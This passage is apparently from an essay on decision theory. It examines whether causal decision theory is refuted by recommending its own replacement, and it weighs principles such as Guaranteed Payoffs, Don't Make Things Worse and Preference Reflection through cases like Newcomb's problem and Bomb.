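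Critics of CDT can point out, though, that CDT is supposed to cover all acts, including the act of adopting a decision theory. An inductive method guides beliefs, and adopting a method is not a belief, so a method can be the best guide to what to believe without being the best one to adopt. Lewis asked how someone who wants accuracy could justify staying with a method that she expects to be less accurate than a rival. Critics can also ask how someone who wants money could justify staying with CDT when, by a causal calculation, another procedure would make her richer.

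The causal theorist accepts that, before the prediction is made, the agent should change its decision procedure if it can. CDT therefore lacks something like stable trust, because an agent that relies on it, expects to meet predictors, and can rewrite itself will soon stop relying on it. This is a good reason not to choose CDT as a lasting guide for such an agent. But it doesn't show that CDT is false unless a correct theory of rational choice must be one that an agent could keep using as a guide, and Parfit's examples give some reason to doubt that.

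The causal theorist still has to say what the agent believes after the change. If it still believes CDT, it will take one box while thinking it ought to take both, which is akratic. If its beliefs change as well, then CDT has recommended believing something false. Neither possibility is contradictory, and she already holds that one-boxing is irrational. But she has to accept that the agent she recommends becoming will be irrational in either its actions or its beliefs about rationality. Followers of a theory that recommended itself would not face this choice.

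### Rules that recommend themselves too easily

Even if a correct theory must recommend itself, many bad theories do too. Lewis borrows the example of a crystal-gazer who checks whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it, and sees "Yes". Similarly, a decision rule could tell people to choose it whenever they are choosing a decision theory, and to take the option with the lowest expected utility in every other decision. Its followers would never replace it, even though it would ruin them.

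Yudkowsky gives a less contrived example in a footnote. An agent that always takes the first option in alphabetical order will choose "alphabetical" if it has to choose a decision theory, since, as he remarks, no decision theory comes earlier in the alphabet. The agent is stable as long as that remains true, but it would switch to any theory with an earlier name, such as "absolute".

Strong enough desires can make any theory stable, as with Yudkowsky's proud causal theorist, who values her way of thinking above any payoff. The same pride would make another agent stick with EDT, so we can't use it to judge either theory. One can exclude such cases by considering only agents that care about outcomes, not how they make decisions.

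That restriction doesn't exclude the alphabetical agent, which is stable without caring about its method. Lewis avoided the equivalent problem by requiring immodesty only of methods that were otherwise adequate. Decision theorists need a similar restriction. Anyone would rather follow CDT than the alphabetical rule, even though only the alphabetical rule always recommends itself, because CDT gives good advice in nearly all ordinary decisions.

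## Does the criterion beg the question against causal decision theory?

Causal decision theory (CDT) and its serious rivals all give good advice in ordinary decisions, so critics who prefer a rival rely heavily on the fact that CDT recommends its own replacement. Causal theorists suspect that this argument assumes its conclusion, and they raise three objections. First, comparing decision theories requires a rule for working out how well an agent would do with each, and the theories disagree about that rule. Second, the demand that a theory recommend itself conflicts with another principle that seems at least as plausible. Third, causal theorists can propose their own consistency requirements, which their rivals fail to meet.

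### How to score a decision theory

Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time, and an agent must decide today whether to become a one-boxer or a two-boxer. Which does better depends on how she compares them, and sometimes on when the prediction takes place:

| What she compares | The prediction is tomorrow | The prediction was yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| What becoming each would cause | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
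| What becoming each would be evidence of | One-boxing, by $979,000 | One-boxing, by $979,000 |
| The average winnings of all agents of each kind | One-boxing, by $979,000 | One-boxing, by $979,000 |
| The average winnings of agents who have the same amount in box B | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between measures when they say that followers of functional decision theory (FDT) get more utility. Sometimes they seem to mean an agent's total over a lifetime, sometimes her average if she faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes what she would receive in a possible situation that isn't her own. Causal theorists believe that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so MacAskill says that asserting that FDT does better there is "simply begging the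 question".

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on what the parent knows. A parent who doesn't know what a long-dead predictor put in the boxes should hope that the daughter follows FDT or evidential decision theory (EDT), but a parent who knows the contents when the daughter doesn't should hope that she follows CDT and gets the extra $1,000. So asking what we would want for someone we love doesn't settle which measure to use.

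Collecting more cases doesn't settle the dispute. Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any pair of theories, we can invent cases where one does better on average than the other. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests asking which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on this test than selfish followers of FDT, but admits that he can't prove to a defender of FDT that it is the right test.

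Yudkowsky recognised a similar difficulty in his own argument. He calls a problem time-invariant if an agent who performs a given act gets the same outcome no matter when she decided on it. In such a problem, he argues, agents who pay to decide early do no better than agents who make the same choice at the last moment, so a theory that makes its followers pay is inconsistent over time. Newcomb's problem is time-invariant in this sense, since one-boxers get the million no matter when they decided. A causal theorist will object that committing to one-box causes the million to be there only if the commitment comes before the prediction.

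Yudkowsky concedes that his argument contains a "subtle assumption" about when the timing of a decision matters. A causal theorist could say that it matters whenever the early and late decisions have different effects, in which case Newcomb's problem isn't time-invariant. Yudkowsky looks only at outcomes, because they are the purpose of having a decision theory. But the causal theorist also cares about outcomes, and disagrees about which of them an agent should take into account when choosing.

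She can also deny that a follower of CDT changes her mind. Yudkowsky discusses a game of Edward McClennen's in which Row moves first and Column responds. The labels here are simplified:

| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts Column | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row plays safe | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Column does better by exploiting, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2. Column would therefore give up almost 1 to bind itself to cooperate, provided Row could see that it had. Column would always rather exploit a trusting Row, so its preferences never change, and it would give up the payoff only to influence Row's move. Similarly, a follower of CDT prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction, and binds herself only to influence the predictor. Ulysses, by contrast, orders his crew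 to tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens to change what he wants.

A good reply is that the critic doesn't need her own scoring rule, because CDT's calculation itself favours becoming a one-boxer if the prediction will be made tomorrow. Yudkowsky therefore asks causal theorists to concede the fact that followers of CDT who foresee Newcomb's problem would prefer a different procedure, whatever the theorists think this shows.

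But by the same calculation, two-boxing is better if the prediction was made yesterday, and even today the best choice is to become son of CDT, which ignores earlier predictions. The critic has to let the earlier calculation override the later one to conclude that one-boxing is rational in front of the boxes, and has to use a measure that causal theorists reject to conclude that FDT is better than son of CDT. The complaint about scoring is correct about both further conclusions, but it doesn't undermine the original finding.

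Oesterheld and Conitzer's case of the two $1 boxes is a partial exception, because CDT's later advice in that case is bad by CDT's own standard, even when assessed after the prediction. CDT still doesn't recommend the procedure that its critics favour.

### Bomb

That CDT recommends its own replacement counts against it only if a correct theory can't do this. Call this requirement the ban on self-effacement: if a theory makes it rational to adopt a procedure, the theory must also count the choices that procedure produces as rational. Some people sympathetic to CDT find a different principle more compelling:

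**Don't Make Things Worse:** If a decision would definitely make things worse, it is not rational.

Read broadly, this already settles Newcomb's problem, because leaving the visible $1,000 makes the agent $1,000 poorer whatever is in box B. One-boxers will reject that reading, and using it against them would beg the question in the other direction. MacAskill proposes a narrower principle:

Under **Guaranteed Payoffs**, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each option would yield should choose the option that yields the most.

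Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what each action will yield should choose the one with the highest payoff. The principle doesn't presuppose CDT. Followers of EDT can accept it too, since they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the boxes are transparent. FDT violates the principle, and MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show how serious the violation is.

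The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb there only because the simulation took the right-hand box. The predictor, who makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note explaining this. The person choosing has a happy life ahead of her and will never meet anyone or face another prediction.

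CDT and EDT tell her to pay the $100. FDT tells her to take the bomb. If her decision function had the output "left" in this situation, the simulation would have gone left too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Suppose she would give $1 trillion to avoid burning to death. Before the prediction, the policies compare as follows:

- Go left even on seeing a bomb: $1 trillion × 1 in a trillion trillion = a trillionth of a dollar lost
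- Go right on seeing a bomb: almost exactly $100 lost

Paying would be the better policy only if she valued avoiding this death at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But once she can see the bomb, these averages may seem irrelevant. MacAskill considers FDT's advice here much less plausible than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

A commenter on his post notes that the case depends on what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty left-hand box, an agent can plan to go left when the box is empty and right when it holds a bomb. She then never pays unless the predictor makes a mistake, and FDT agrees that she should avoid the bomb. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, but then anyone who sees a bomb might be simulated. A selfish person would reason that going left can't hurt her if she is simulated but will kill her if she is real, so she should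 go right. Updateless theories can't accommodate this reasoning, because they assume that agents don't give special weight to whichever copy they are.

### The reply from the prior

Replying to MacAskill, Demski argues that going left is optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. The stated error rate implies that someone who would go left hardly ever sees a bomb. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under the whole setup. If a trillion agents went through this one and all would go right, they would pay about $100 trillion in total. If all would go left, they would pay nothing, and the chance that even one of them died would be about one in a trillion. In his view, an agent who would go left and does see a bomb is unlucky, like a gambler who took a bet at very good odds and lost.

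MacAskill objected that judging by the prior gives silly results. Suppose you start out believing that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then taste both and find that you prefer hummus. By your prior, avocado still looks better. Demski answers that the best policy, judged by the prior, is to choose whichever you turn out to like, since what you would eat after finding that you prefer hummus has no effect on the case where you find that you prefer avocado.

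This answers the sandwich objection and gives a clear sense in which going left is optimal. But it doesn't show that an agent who can see the bomb should still care about the odds she faced before she saw it. The gambler has already lost her money, while the agent can still avoid the bomb by paying $100.

The prior seems more relevant when the stakes are small. Suppose someone offers to toss a fair coin and pay you $2 if you win, while you pay her $1 if you lose. She will pay only if she predicts that you would pay if you lost, and nothing else in your life depends on it. After losing, you can be certain that paying makes you $1 poorer, so paying violates Guaranteed Payoffs. But before the toss, the bet is worth 50 cents to someone who would pay and nothing to someone who wouldn't. Paying the dollar violates the same principle as setting off a bomb, but is much less shocking.

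Schwarz's example is closer to ordinary life. A man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no risk of further demands. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, and calls the advice insane. He adds that neither side can prove its judgement "from neutral premises".

Schwarz offers another explanation of why stubborn agents do well. If the man were so proud that he would rather be ruined than submit, he would refuse under CDT, and blackmailers would leave him alone. Likewise, someone who cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as about her own will cooperate with the twin under CDT. Evolution or an engineer could therefore get many of FDT's benefits by changing what agents want. Such changes wouldn't make anyone take one box in Newcomb's problem, but he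 thinks situations like it practically never arise.

### Why the two principles conflict

No theory that lets agents make very profitable commitments can satisfy both the ban on self-effacement and Don't Make Things Worse. A version of Bomb with one detail changed shows this. In this version, the predictor will examine the agent tomorrow, and the agent settles today what she will do if she sees a bomb.

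1. Committing herself to go left saves her almost $100 on average, by a causal calculation as well as by the others. So it is rational to commit herself.
2. If the predictor makes a mistake, the commitment will lead her to take a bomb that she can see.
3. According to Don't Make Things Worse, taking the bomb is irrational.
4. According to the ban on self-effacement, taking the bomb is rational, because it was rational to adopt the procedure that leads to it.

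Steps (3) and (4) contradict each other. CDT avoids the contradiction by rejecting the ban, and policy-selecting FDT avoids it by rejecting Don't Make Things Worse. A theory could keep both principles by denying (1) and forbidding agents to adopt any procedure that might lead them to knowingly make things worse. Its followers would have to turn down the commitment and pay the $100. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, they would have to remain two-boxers and would usually leave with $1,000. This seems worse than giving up either principle.

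Critics of CDT argue that Don't Make Things Worse supports the theory less than it seems to. The principle sounds just as plausible as a claim about people ("a rational person would never knowingly make things worse") or about policies ("knowingly making things worse is never good policy"). CDT recommends becoming someone who violates these versions. If the original intuition was vague enough to cover all three, it doesn't fully support CDT.

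A causal theorist may answer that her intuition isn't vague. Suppose a pill would make her the sort of person who sets off the bomb, and taking it before the prediction would very probably earn her a million dollars. She thinks taking the pill seems sensible but setting off the bomb seems crazy. She doesn't find it odd that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally later.

A causal theorist can go on believing that there is a correct theory of rational choice and drop the assumption that it recommends itself. When two properties we expected something to have turn out to conflict, we often conclude that it has only one of them. The conflict could instead mean that no theory of rational choice is correct, just as Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more candidates from voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

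The charge of begging the question is strongest here. The ban on self-effacement is a premise of the argument against CDT, and someone more confident of Don't Make Things Worse has a consistent reason to reject it. She can't use her principle to refute an updateless theorist either, because he has an equally consistent reason to reject that principle. A person with no prior commitment can still weigh the two principles, and may reasonably find Bomb more troubling than self-effacement, or the reverse.

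### The causal theorist's own tests

Causal theorists can also demand agreement between an agent's earlier and later views. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that your present credence in a claim should match what you expect your future credence to be. Arntzenius proposes a similar principle for desires:

**Desire Reflection:** D₁(A) = E₁[D₂(A)]

D₁ is how desirable option A seems to you now, D₂ is how desirable it will seem later, and E₁ is your present expectation. Suppose you would pay 10 cents today to change Thursday's orange juice to coffee, but know that tomorrow you would pay 10 cents to change it back. You violate the principle, and a merchant could make 20 cents from you if you didn't foresee the second offer. Arntzenius needs only a weaker version, which forbids foreseeable changes that result merely from gaining evidence. EDT violates even this version in Newcomb's problem,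 as Mary's foreseeable change of mind showed. CDT satisfies it as long as each causal hypothesis is detailed enough to fix the outcome of each act, or at least the chances of each possible outcome.

Schwarz's *Desire Reflection* (2008) shows that this test is too strict if we measure desirability as EDT does. A $1 lottery ticket gives a woman a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without one, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning through an administrative error. She should obviously buy the ticket. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought it, she learns whether she won. Either way, not having bought the ticket would then be better news by $1. She could foresee this change in desirability, but it doesn't make buying the ticket a mistake.

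In *Preference Reflection*, Schwarz therefore defends a principle about which option is more worth choosing, not which would be better news:

**General Preference Reflection** is the principle that if every possible answer to some question would lead you to favour A over B, you should favour A over B before you know the answer.

If the question is what box B contains, the principle supports two-boxing, because a friend who had looked inside would recommend it whatever she saw. A special case of the principle is that if you know one option is better than another in light of all the facts, you should prefer it. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells base their case for two-boxing on a similar link between rational choice and what would actually be best. They reject the usual argument from causal dominance because, they say, its main principle has counterexamples.

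Schwarz has no proof to hand that CDT satisfies the general principle. For Lewis's version of CDT, reasoning like Arntzenius's provides one. Let q be a possible answer to the question, and assume that an act and a causal hypothesis K together fix the outcome:

Σ P(q) × [Σ P(K | q) × U(A and K)] = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

The part in square brackets is the causal value of A after learning q, and the right-hand side is its value now. If A has a higher value than B after every possible answer, it must also have a higher value now. Versions of CDT in which the agent must reconsider as she becomes surer of her choice would need a separate proof.

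The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, offers a counterexample. A soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before tomorrow's battle. Armour would greatly improve his chance of surviving, so he should buy it. Suppose a time-traveller is going to tell him whether he survives. After either answer he would prefer drink, because armour is a waste of money if he will die and unnecessary if he will live. Yet he should prefer armour now.

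Schwarz doesn't accept this. If the soldier learns that he will die and decides against armour, he should think it likely that he will die of a wound the armour would have prevented, which makes his decision look like a mistake. Schwarz suspects that people's intuitions about the armour will divide along the same lines as their intuitions about Newcomb's problem, so the example would not help settle the dispute between CDT and EDT. The example also resembles the argument of the student who won't study because he is going to pass or fail anyway. Unlike the student, the soldier would know the result, and EDT gives that knowledge a weight that CDT does not.

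No theory passes all the tests:

| | CDT | EDT | FDT that updates | FDT that selects policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Preference Reflection | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Choose what is best in light of all the facts | Passes | Fails, or rejects the idea | Fails | Fails |
| Guaranteed Payoffs | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Ban on self-effacement | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes, if ideal agents have suitable logical counterfactuals |

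Policy-selecting FDT passes the first test because its followers would still prefer to take one box after looking inside, whatever they found. Ahmed rejects the idea behind the second test because he denies that an act can be best in light of all the facts.

CDT has trouble with a stronger requirement. Arntzenius, borrowing from an Edith Piaf song, suggests that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting her decision. In a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't one and −100 if he is, while not pressing it is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 90% chance if he presses the button, and no chance if he doesn't:

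- Before he decides, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9
- Once he is sure he will press, it is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89
- Once he is sure he won't press, it is worth 10

Whatever he decides, CDT makes him wish he had decided otherwise. This doesn't violate Desire Reflection, because his later valuations still average 8.9 when weighted by how likely he is to reach each decision. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce holds that foreseeable regret isn't irrational if the agent has used all the available evidence about what her acts will cause. A causal theorist who agrees with Joyce can't criticise EDT merely because its followers foresee regret. She needs a narrower principle, such as General Preference Reflection.

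General Preference Reflection and the ban on self-effacement differ over whether an agent's earlier or later self has authority. According to the friend argument, an agent should defer to someone who knows more, as her later self will. According to the argument from self-modification, the later self should respect what the earlier self would have arranged. A causal theorist can justify deferring only to the later self by pointing out, correctly, that it is better informed. Her critic can answer, also correctly, that the earlier self had more influence over the outcome.

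The complaint about symmetry therefore shows that critics need a reason to prefer their test to the causal theorist's. It doesn't show that their test is circular, and other theories' failures on different tests don't mean that CDT passes this one. Evidential theorists gain the least from this exchange, because EDT violates both the ban and General Preference Reflection.

### Can verdicts about cases justify a theory?

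Both sides rely on verdicts about particular cases, such as that nobody should take the bomb or that identical twins should cooperate. A more radical objection is that no such verdict can justify a decision theory. To say that an agent should go right in Bomb is to say that she has decisive reasons to do so. The verdict depends on those reasons and can't add to them. Using it to justify a theory would be like feeling strongly that you should play a dice game whose odds you can't work out, and concluding that the odds must be in your favour.

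On this view, a verdict can still help us find reasons. The verdict about twins suggests two possible reasons: that evidence about the other twin matters in itself, or that an agent is an algorithm that both twins run. We should then ask whether either idea is believable apart from the verdict. We shouldn't accept that an agent is an algorithm *because* this supports cooperation, since the idea is supposed to justify the verdict. Spohn's argument for one-boxing comes closer to meeting this standard, since it starts from a claim about what causes the prediction.

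One reply is that a strong intuition may reflect good reasons that we haven't yet put into words. A chess master's feeling that a move is bad can work like this, but chess masters find out which of their feelings were right, and nobody gets comparable feedback about long-dead predictors. Another reply is that we should adjust verdicts and principles until they fit together. That is a good way to discover reasons, but the objection is that agreement with a verdict doesn't itself make a principle more likely to be true.

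The objection seems too strong if it gives verdicts no weight, because it is hard to know how plausible a principle is without considering what it implies. Don't Make Things Worse is persuasive partly because setting off the bomb seems clearly wrong. But the objection still weakens attempts to settle the dispute by finding more striking cases.

The view that only the reasons for an act can justify it also threatens the argument from self-modification, though that argument isn't a verdict about a single case. If the view is right, a clash between what an agent does now and what she would earlier have arranged doesn't show which of the two was wrong. Some who hold this view suspect that it undermines most Dutch book arguments too, because these criticise a pattern of choices without saying what is wrong with any one of them. Anyone who rejects the argument from self-modification on these grounds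 would then have to give up a standard argument for maximising expected utility, which CDT also relies on.
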